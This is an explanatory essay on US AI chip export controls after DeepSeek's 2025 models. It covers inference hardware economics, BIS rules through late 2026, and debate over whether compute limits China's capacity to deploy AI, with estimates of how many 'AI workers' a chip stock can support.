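# Inference compute as national AI capacity: the case for chip export controls after DeepSeek

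## US chip export controls and DeepSeek's 2025 releases

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the specialised chips that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes these export controls, which require a licence for certain chips and chipmaking equipment. BIS has generally refused licences for the best chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says the controls' long-run aim is to limit the computing power, or compute, that Chinese companies can obtain to develop and deploy advanced AI models.

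DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released a language model called V3 in December 2024 and another, R1, on 20 January 2025. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judged them broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024. Within a week of R1's release, DeepSeek's app led Apple's US download chart, and Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, lost more than $600 billion of market value in a day. Many commentators in both countries concluded that US export controls had failed, since a company without legal access to the best chips had nearly caught up, apparently for $5.6 million. Others replied that chips still limit how much AI a country can run, even when a shortage of them cannot stop it from training one good model.

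### What the $5.6 million covers

Training is the computation that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts text well. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek reported that the full training of V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for one hour). It used Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Pre-training, in which the model learns from a large body of text, took 2.664 million GPU hours, or less than two months on 2,048 chips. Extending the length of text that V3 can handle took another 119,000, and post-training, which refines the model's answers, took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the full training cost $5.576 million.

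DeepSeek stated in the same report that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes the cost of running V3 for users. The figure is a notional rent, not the cost of owning a data centre. CSIS cites an estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, based on anonymous industry sources, that DeepSeek and its parent had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers.

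*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a further 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same price, for turning V3's base model into R1 and an experimental forerunner, R1-Zero. This figure counts only H800 time, so it omits the preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with older A100 chips.

Even with these omissions, DeepSeek trained its model efficiently. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 hours to train, about eleven times as many as DeepSeek's model, and performed comparably or worse. The paper concludes that even the most effective hardware controls cannot completely halt progress in targeted countries. Yet DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in July 2024 that money had never been the company's difficulty, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

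### What happens after training

Inference is the computation a trained model performs to produce answers or actions. A company trains a given model once but pays for inference every time somebody uses it. The usual measure of that use is the token, a unit of text (often part of a word) that the model reads or writes.

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek produced this behaviour by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted problems and a program rewarded correct final answers. Over the training of R1-Zero, accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew steadily longer, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. DeepSeek allowed up to 32,768 tokens per response at first and 65,536 later. Training by this method also requires inference, because the model has to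 generate answers to learn from them. Each round of R1-Zero's training began with the model generating 8,192 answers.

AI agents also increase demand for inference compute because they carry out tasks over many steps, such as searching files, writing code and checking the result, and they read and write tokens at each step. A country that wants to use reasoning models and agents widely therefore needs far more inference compute than one that uses simple chatbots just as widely.

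### Why generating tokens depends on memory

Inference has two phases. In the first, prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of the user's prompt in parallel. In the second, decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains that prefill resembles training and that the speed of arithmetic often limits it. During decode, the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory for every token but does little arithmetic with each parameter, so the usual limit is memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory.

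V3 gives a sense of the proportions. It uses 37 billion of its parameters for any one token. At one byte per parameter, the hardware has to read 37 gigabytes and perform about 74 billion operations. An H100 would need roughly 11 milliseconds for the reading and 0.04 milliseconds for the arithmetic. Nvidia's H20, a later chip for the Chinese market, would need about 9 milliseconds and 0.25 milliseconds. The H20 does arithmetic 6.7 times more slowly and still finishes first. (In practice operators spread V3 over many chips, since no single one of these can hold it.)

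Operators narrow the gap by batching, which means serving many requests together so that the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. The gain is limited because each request has its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far, which the chip must also read. V3 also sends different tokens through different parts of the network, so a larger batch requires reading more of the parameters. In *Think Before You Grid-Search*, Liu (2026) analyzed a later DeepSeek model of the same size on 16 H20s. With 64 requests at once, decode involved about 11 operations per byte read, while an H20 can perform 74 in the time it takes to read a byte and an H100 about 590. At 80% bandwidth use, an H20 would therefore use 12% of its arithmetic capacity and an H100 about 1.5%.

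| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Peak 8-bit operations per second | Operations per byte read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 1,979 trillion | about 590 |
| H800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 1,979 trillion | about 590 |
| H20 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 296 trillion | about 74 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 1,979 trillion | about 410 |

The first three rows are the manufacturer's specifications as Liu gives them. The H200 has the same computing performance as the H100 but more memory. The H800 looks identical to the H100 here because Nvidia reduced only the speed at which data moves between chips.

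The H20 is therefore poor for training but good for decode. However, *SPAD* (2025) found in simulations that decode becomes more sensitive to computing performance when batches are large. A weak processor will also be slow to read the long prompts that agents often produce. Memory size matters too, because it limits how many caches a system can hold. Liu calculated that the 16 H20s could theoretically serve about 70 requests at once, with 8,000 tokens of text each, under one way of dividing the work and about 644 under another. Software evidently changes these limits a good deal.

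### The rules from 2022 to July 2025

BIS issued the first controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. They covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. According to CSIS, officials expected this to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a chip from 2017, and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a substitute. Nvidia instead made chips it could legally sell by lowering the interconnect speed of its existing products. It made the A800 by blowing fuses on finished A100s, and the H800 by modestly re-engineering the H100. The lower speed did little to hurt inference on the H800. Large models run across several chips, but Ma and Patterson point out that the messages between chips during decode are often small, so delay matters more than how much data the links can carry.

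Former officials told CSIS that the government had understood the problem by December 2022. It changed the thresholds in October 2023, which ended legal sales of the A800 and H800. In the intervening year, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, including some chips with little use in AI. Nvidia then offered the H20, whose computing performance fell below the new limits. The 2023 rule sharply limited what Chinese companies could legally buy for training, but the H20 had more memory bandwidth than the H100.

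On 2 December 2024 BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips and supplies the bandwidth that decode needs. It also added 140 entities to its list of restricted parties, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. A Chinese manufacturer that can make processors but cannot get enough of this memory will produce fewer usable AI chips, which reduces the domestic supply available for inference.

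A broader plan, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have created a worldwide system of tiered chip licensing. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. By then the H20 had become the main point of dispute. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped sales of the best inference chip that Chinese companies could legally import. In July the government said it would grant licences.

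### H200 sales and China's response

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales to China of the H200 and a comparable AMD chip in exchange for a 25% fee. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January, replacing a presumption that license applications would be denied with case-by-case review. The policy covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes, which gives the H200 about 15,800. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* lists a second ceiling of 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, which the H200 also falls below.

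The rule caps exports of each chip to China at half the quantity sold in the United States. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) put that cap at up to 850,000 H200s. Exporters must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders, and they must send the chips through an independent laboratory in the United States, which allows the government to collect its fee as an import tariff. An H200 has 6.7 times the computing performance of an H20 but only 1.2 times the memory bandwidth, so the gain is largest in training and in reading prompts. Decode benefits mainly from the extra memory capacity, which leaves room for more simultaneous requests.

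Whether H200s reached China after the US permitted their sale also depended on Beijing. CNAS, a Washington think tank, cites reports that Chinese customs authorities told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and that officials told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. The officials were also reportedly discussing exemptions for universities and for research and development. Beijing published no formal ban. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from early 2026, notes that China can approve imports selectively or make them conditional on purchases of domestic chips. Chinese policy, as well as American rules, may therefore have contributed to any shortage of American chips in China after January 2026.

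### Data centres outside China

All these rules covered the physical movement of goods. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, before November 2026, US controls therefore did not bar a data centre in a third country from renting chips to a Chinese company that could not have imported them.

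A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows that opening. A supplier now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s. This measure counts only arithmetic, so the same number of H200s also fits under the threshold, despite having over 40% more memory bandwidth. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to linked data centres combined, and a later change of use can trigger the licence requirement even if the original sale was lawful. Operators that already supply this much compute to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain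 a licence or "face future export restrictions."

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to prevent companies from using remote access to get around the existing limits on shipments. Because it is an interim final rule, it took effect immediately, and BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027.

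ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report of 16 November, said that the United States still banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China and that the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under the export-control law. Senators had proposed letting Congress review chip licences, having the Commerce Department track chips after sale, and compelling allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

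## The argument that computing power limits how much AI a country can run

Lennart Heim led compute research at RAND, an American policy institute, when DeepSeek released R1. He had already made much of this argument in a conversation with Chris Miller, author of the semiconductor history *Chip War*, for ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. Heim said export controls reduce the number of chips a country can obtain over several years, but do not immediately stop it from training an advanced model. With fewer chips, its companies run fewer experiments and might serve one million users instead of ten million. Having fewer users means they get less data and less revenue to spend on more chips. Heim granted that Chinese state subsidies could replace some of that revenue. He said it was still unknown whether China had enough compute to deploy its models widely.

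Heim developed the argument over the next few months, partly with co-authors. Heim and Huang published an essay in January 2025, days after R1 appeared. In February came an article and a podcast for Just Security, an online forum on law and security, and a commentary with Ashley Lin, RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) followed in April. Taken together, the texts support four premises and a conclusion:

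1. Training one competitive model takes a small part of a large country's chips.
2. Developing many models, serving many users and running many agents take far more.
3. Reasoning models and agents raise the compute that each task requires.
4. Running models also produces training data, and better methods come from experiments, so a country short of chips improves its models more slowly.
5. Chip controls therefore restrict a country's whole AI industry more than they restrict any single training run.

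Benchmarks compare one country's best model with another's, so they do not measure the difference in scale that the second premise describes. On the Just Security podcast, Heim imagined China training one good model and serving it to 10 million users, while the rest of the world supported five competitive companies and billions of users.

For the third premise, he told ChinaTalk that a model which takes ten seconds to answer instead of one keeps its chips from other users for the extra time. Batching reduces this effect, but longer answers still use more chip time. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, argues that if each task needs 100 times as much inference, a developer with a fixed stock of chips can run a new model on only 1% as many tasks at once.

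The fourth premise links deployment to development. Heim and Huang noted that companies use reasoning models to generate synthetic data, which is text written by one model to train another. Lin and Heim compared model development to chemistry, where a laboratory tries many mixtures and discards most of them.

The conclusion also requires that the controls reduce China's supply of chips, and Heim did not claim that they reliably did. According to RAND, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, in breach of the rules. Heim estimated that they were equivalent to about 1 million H100s, far more than any estimate of smuggling. The first four premises can hold even where enforcement fails, because a country short of chips for some other reason would face the same limits on deployment.

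Heim also limited the argument. He and Huang wrote that a shortage of compute could seriously hinder uses that need large-scale deployment, such as mass surveillance, but would matter less for single-user applications. On the podcast, Heim added the example of one company using AI to speed up its own research. A government that wants AI for a small team of weapons designers or hackers can give that team priority access to compute. The surveillance example probably fits language models reading a whole population's messages better than it fits cameras, since Heim told ChinaTalk that China might already lead in computer vision. The exception for single users also shrinks as AI uses more compute per task, which is the third premise. OpenAI showed its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, according to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, and few individuals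 could pay for that on many tasks.

### The factory and the AI workers

The April commentary compares AI compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it cannot make many products or supply a large market. Its unit costs are also higher because it spreads its fixed costs over fewer sales. A competitor with ten factories can cut prices and experiment with new lines. Heim added that a country short of chips would have fewer AI services and chips to export.

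The comparison explains well how China can have a good model and still be short of computing power, but its point about economies of scale is less certain. Spreading fixed costs matters most when development is expensive and each extra user is cheap to serve, as with ordinary software. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes that heavy inference moves costs from development to use, which could leave more room for small companies. In that case, the country with more chips could still serve more people, but with a smaller cost advantage per user.

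Heim also compares AI systems to "virtual employees" who do cognitive work remotely. The number an economy can employ depends on its compute, so the tenfold American lead that Heim estimated would mean about ten times as many AI workers, in fields from drug discovery to logistics. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* adds that compute could also determine how skilled each worker is, because reasoning models improve when they think for longer. The same chips can run many workers that think briefly or fewer that think for longer. The number of workers therefore means little without a measure of how much each one thinks, and it does not show whether employers have useful work for them.

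### Access and performance effects

Efficient models such as V3 seem at first to weaken the case for chips. Heim's answer relies on a distinction from earlier work. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, described how an investment of *i* dollars becomes a model with performance *p*:

*p* = *a*(*h*(*i*))

Here *h* converts dollars into computing operations and depends on the price of hardware. The function *a* converts operations into performance and depends on the quality of the algorithms. Both improve over time. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given investment buys a better model each year. Developers with the most compute therefore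 reach new capabilities first, and small developers reach them later as costs fall.

DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million looks less surprising when compared with existing trends. Heim estimated in a Just Security article that, on those trends, the final training run for a GPT-4-level model should have cost about $3 million by early 2025.

The model assumes that everyone can use the improvements. It also has an important exception, because many applications have a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have exceeded 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more compute adds almost nothing. Pilz and colleagues concluded that near such a ceiling the leader's advantage shrinks and smaller developers catch up.

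Pilz and colleagues modelled training, but similar reasoning applies to inference. The amount of AI work a country can run is roughly the number of chips it has multiplied by the work each chip does. If a new method doubles the work per chip everywhere, every country can run twice as much and the ratio between any two stays the same. The ratio changes if one country keeps better methods to itself, and it matters less if the country with fewer chips can already run all the AI work it can use.

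Recent figures do not suggest that demand is near that point. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, reported in *Data Insights* in November 2026 that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6 times in a year while compute capacity had grown 2.6 times, so each unit of compute supported almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Yet *The Epoch Brief*, also from Epoch AI, had reported in June 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

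### How developers divide their compute

Heim and Huang supported their argument by saying that AI companies typically spend 60–80% of their compute on deployment, and did so even before reasoning models. Epoch AI's later estimates for leading developers are lower. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) found that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D) in 2025, and that R&D took the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI also estimated spending at Anthropic from press reports, and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai from their stock-market listing documents. The last column below follows from those figures.

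| Company | Period | R&D compute ($ million) | Inference compute ($ million) | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 40% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | 142 | 38 | 21% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | 183 | 9 | 5% |

None of the four companies reaches 60%, but inference's true share could be higher. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also run on the clouds of partners such as Amazon and Microsoft, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether to count that capacity as the developer's. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that Z.ai earns over 60% of its revenue from systems installed on customers' premises. Much of the inference on Z.ai's models therefore probably doesn't appear in its accounts. R&D also includes a great deal of inference, as R1's training did.

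A country also divides its compute differently than a developer does. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Other users may use a much larger share of their compute for deployment.

The 60–80% figure therefore looks too high for leading developers in 2024 and 2025. Heim's first premise is better supported. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. (These are shares of money, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.) Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A company short of chips could therefore protect its flagship model and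 cut other work, as Heim argued. But the two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, had far more research to cut than service to users, so the fourth premise matters more than Heim's emphasis on deployment suggests.

### Objections that chips constrain China less than Heim supposed

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that scarcity fosters innovation. Engineers with plentiful compute have little pressure to economise, but DeepSeek's engineers had to find efficient methods, so the controls may have sped up China's progress in AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the use of chips as a permanent chokepoint.

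Lin and Heim gave three answers to the claim about scarcity. First, they argued that efficiency improves everywhere, including at American companies. Over the previous 12 years, algorithmic advances had halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. Second, they argued that scarcity limits the experiments through which engineers discover efficient methods. If less compute produced better innovation, they wrote, startups with few chips would lead the field. Third, they said the controls needed time, since DeepSeek had bought 10,000 A100s before the restrictions and trained V3 on H800s that the first rules allowed.

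The comparison with startups is weak because large companies also have more money and staff. DeepSeek's own history is better evidence. Lauren Wagner, a researcher and investor who had worked at Google and Meta, said on the Just Security podcast that DeepSeek gave its employees almost unlimited compute. That fits poorly with the idea that the company innovated while short of compute. Heim and Huang quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company needed four times the computing power to match results elsewhere, with a factor of two coming from less efficient use of data.

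The claim that the controls need time to work is harder to test. Heim and Huang did say that the controls would start to constrain Chinese companies when they had to upgrade or expand data centres built before the restrictions. Heim also predicted on the podcast that China would go on developing good models, so another strong Chinese model is no evidence against him, and the argument should be judged by how widely China can use such models. Brookings' objection hardly addresses that question, because it concerns how cheaply companies can train models, not whether more chips would let them serve more users.

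Somala argued in *Ban the H20* that training works best on large clusters of the newest chips, while inference, which depends more on memory, can use older chips and smaller, scattered clusters. Somala estimated that a chip one generation old might deliver 60–70% of a current chip's inference performance. China had large stocks of such chips, and many stood idle after companies abandoned models they had begun during a boom in 2023. Huawei planned to make 100,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2025, and DeepSeek had achieved 60% of an H100's inference performance with the 910C. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* agrees that developers can spread inference across sites much more easily than training.

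Somala also calculated that if China's methods were 30 times as efficient, it could run twice as much inference as the United States with one-fifteenth of the hardware. The 30-fold figure is doubtful. Somala based it on R1's inference costs being about 27 times lower than those of OpenAI's o1, which is close to the difference between the two companies' prices. Prices include profit margins, and Lin and Heim noted that DeepSeek's might be thin. American companies could also adopt DeepSeek's methods, which it had published, although Somala warned that Chinese laboratories might withhold later ones.

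Somala still supported export controls. He argued that Washington should ban H20 sales quickly because older chips stay useful for inference for years, so each month of sales would add to China's capacity for a long time. He accepted that compute limits deployment but thought the rules of early 2025 restricted the wrong kind of compute.

In the ChinaTalk conversation, Miller raised a more basic doubt about whether chips were the constraint at all. Renting AI chips reportedly cost less in China than in the United States, and Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had not increased their capital spending as American companies had. Either fact could mean that demand was weak. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, cites a later report that data centres in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia ran at only 20–30% of capacity. Somala's account of scattered, poorly connected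 chips may explain some of this. Demand also changed after Miller spoke. Somala reported that Chinese orders for H20s jumped following DeepSeek's releases.

### Objections that the constraint matters little

DeepSeek released V3 and R1 as open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, so people abroad could use them without any Chinese chips. By May 2025 several companies were selling access to R1 on their own hardware, and SemiAnalysis found that Microsoft charged 2.5 times DeepSeek's price but responded 25 seconds sooner. Luong counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, and reports that Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service. This objection applies to the claim in Heim's April commentary that the limit on computing power also caps Chinese influence abroad. It leaves the limit on China's own deployment intact.

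Heim had partly accepted the point in February. In his Just Security article, he wrote that open models bring DeepSeek soft power but no direct revenue. On the podcast, he doubted this influence would last, because users would soon switch if Meta released a better model, whereas data centres and telephone networks are harder to replace.

When others run their models, Chinese developers also lose most of the income to the host. Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, observes that developers cannot track in detail how people use models hosted elsewhere. They therefore lose much of the data that Heim's fourth premise describes. Free models are also less appealing when they need heavy inference, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* argues, because the user has to pay for the computation. *Scaling inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends this argument to states: a country with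 more chips and power could outcompete a rival that has the same model.

Luong objects that much industrial AI will consist of small models that companies adapt to one job and run on modest hardware. She cites Nvidia researchers who estimate that small models cost one-tenth to one-thirtieth as much as the largest. At a factory in Guangdong, an AI inspection system using high-definition cameras reduced equipment repair rates by 20% and saved over 1 million renminbi ($140,000) a year. Each system produces data that can improve the next, and China has more factories in which to collect it. Luong concludes that American policy "could be targeting the wrong layer of the competition." But she also reports that a founder of Z.ai called China's high-quality data fragmented and a leading bottleneck.

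Graylin likewise expects the advantage to go to the country that deploys AI most effectively. He points out that China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. Hsu, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, reaches a similar policy conclusion from nearly the opposite premise. *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race* lists reliable electricity among China's binding constraints, along with data centres, cooling and organisations' ability to use AI.

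Of these three writers, only Hsu denies that access to particular chips is still China's main limit on deployment. But he says less advanced hardware is enough only if it is available in large quantities, which is close to what Heim means by compute. Luong and Graylin mostly accept that China has less compute and argue that national advantage comes from other sources. In his April commentary, Heim also treats the use of AI across the economy as the real measure of leadership, so he and Graylin differ mainly over what holds adoption back.

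American analysts disagree about whether compute will decide the AI competition with China. David Feith, in testimony that the Hudson Institute published in June 2026, acknowledged China's engineers and energy but called compute the likely decisive factor. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* proposes compute as the main measure of technological competition between the two countries. Brookings wrote in 2026 that the United States would have a decisive advantage if the competition depended only on compute and a race to human-level AI, but that China was pursuing a different approach. China may already have enough chips to capture most of AI's economic value if that value comes from small models for inspection, translation or routine service, but the size of its chip stock will matter much more if the value comes from agents that reason for hours on difficult work.

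## Estimates of how many AI workers a stock of chips can support

A short formula turns Heim's comparison of AI systems to employees into a number:

*N* = *C* × *s* × *r* ÷ *q*

A stock of *C* chips can support *N* = *Csr*/*q* AI workers, where *s* is the share of chips used for inference, *r* is the number of tokens per second each inference chip generates, and *q* is the number each worker needs. Analysts know *C* only roughly, and *q* depends on what counts as a worker. DeepSeek published a day of its own operating data in early 2025, which is a good public source for *r*.

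### DeepSeek's published day

In the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time, DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each, or 1,814 chips, to handle all use of V3 and R1 through its website, app and API (the interface through which other software calls a model). The servers took in 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, and each answer arrived at 20–22 tokens per second. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces these figures.

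Dividing the output by 86,400 seconds and 1,814 chips gives about 1,070 tokens per second per chip. Each chip was therefore supporting some 50 answers, or streams, at once. A million such chips, half of them on inference, would run about 25 million streams:

1,000,000 × 0.5 × 1,070 ÷ 21 ≈ 25 million

At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, a stream cost about 4 cents an hour.

The average of 1,070 includes chips that generated no output, because DeepSeek ran prefill (processing prompts) and decode (generating answers) on separate servers. It reported 73,700 input tokens per second for each prefill server and 14,800 output tokens per second for each decode server. Those rates imply about 95 prefill servers and 131 decode servers, and the total matches the average number of servers DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek also avoided processing 56% of the input by reusing stored results from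 earlier requests. Work with less repeated input would need more prefill servers, which would lower *r*.

Better software raises *r*. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an open-source copy of DeepSeek's system that generated 22,300 output tokens per second on each server of eight H100s, about 50% more than DeepSeek's decode servers. Part of the gain may come from processing less text, since the test used 2,000-token prompts, while DeepSeek's chips held an average of 4,989 tokens in memory as they generated each new one. vLLM, another open-source project, later reported 2,200 tokens per second per H200, or 17,600 per server of eight.

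### Why a stream is not a worker

A stream is only text arriving at a readable speed, and the number of streams a chip can run depends heavily on how much text each one has to take into account. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated the potential output of 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It assumed that they all ran Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and that each user received at least 35 tokens per second. It calculated how long the chips would spend on arithmetic and on moving data, then adjusted the result to fit 111 real test runs. The last two columns below follow from its totals.

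| Tokens read / written per request | Output tokens per second, all chips | Output tokens per second, per chip | Most streams possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 / 1,000 | 20 billion | about 5,900 | about 570 million |
| 25,000 / 1,000 | 6 billion | about 1,800 | about 170 million |
| 128,000 / 1,000 | 500 million | about 150 | about 14 million |

The longest requests cut the number of streams by a factor of 40. Epoch AI treated 25,000 tokens as typical for coding agents and noted that long coding sessions can reach several hundred thousand. DeepSeek's users made lighter requests than any in the table, with fewer than four input tokens per output token. A million H800s running agents would therefore support far fewer than 25 million streams.

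Larger models also produce fewer tokens per chip. Errors raise *q*, since a worker that succeeds on half its attempts uses about twice as many tokens per finished task, and somebody has to check the results. Demand is also uneven. DeepSeek used 278 servers at its peak, 23% above the average, and moved some to research and training at night. An employer that needs all its AI workers during office hours must have enough chips for the peak.

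### Epoch AI's estimate of digital workers

For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, Epoch AI divided the tokens the model generated in a day by the number a person would "process" in a working day. It estimated the daily tokens in two ways. The first used OpenAI's inference chips, perhaps 480,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would match a mixed stock's computing power), which could generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second multiplied about 4 billion daily ChatGPT messages by 4,000 tokens per message and added a quarter for API customers, which gave 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and used a median of 19 trillion.

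Epoch AI assumed that people think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. On that basis, GPT-5 did the work of 80 million people. But a model may need more tokens than a person for the same job. On software tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day's work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining both approaches, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

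The count applies only to tasks that AI can already do. Epoch AI stressed that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million people, because most jobs include tasks at which current models fail however much compute they use. A different method, dividing OpenAI's compute by a rough figure for the human brain (10<sup>15</sup> operations per second), gives only about 100,000 workers.

On the METR figures, the million H800s in the earlier example would do the daily work of 6 to 58 million people. This range assumes that prompts are short and that DeepSeek's models could do the tasks with as few tokens as GPT-5, so even the lower figure may be too high. More recent data on chips would change the estimate less than a different value of *q* would. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put OpenAI's total stock at 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with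 1.1 million in the digital-worker estimate.

### National shares of AI compute

Heim's estimate of a tenfold American lead in AI workers is based only on *C*. The text of the April 2025 RAND commentary puts American compute at "roughly 10 times" China's, but the chart shows 77% for the United States and 12% for China, a ratio of 6.4 to 1.

Some later estimates are above 10 to 1 and others are below, partly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned over 70%. That ratio of at least 13 to 1 excludes smuggled chips and the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's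 total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The newest estimate, from October 2026, uses customs records to work out where chips ended up. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself, a ratio of about 7 to 1. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%, so the American lead is probably still growing. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average.

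ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the absolute size of China's chip stock in two ways. One analyst counted chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented Western capacity, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague who had not seen that result added up China's AI workloads and got 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second figure depends on an estimate that 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. The workloads need about 558,000 H100-equivalents, which the colleague divided by that share. A share of 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million.

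For chips located in each country, then, 7 to 1 is a better-supported starting point than 10 to 1.

### From a compute ratio to a worker ratio

Ten times the compute supports ten times the workers only if both countries use equally demanding models, run them equally efficiently and give the same share of chips to inference. If Chinese employers use a model that needs a third as much compute per token, each chip generates three times as many tokens, and a ratio of 10 to 1 falls to about 3.3 to 1. With the October 2026 shares, it falls to 2.4 to 1.

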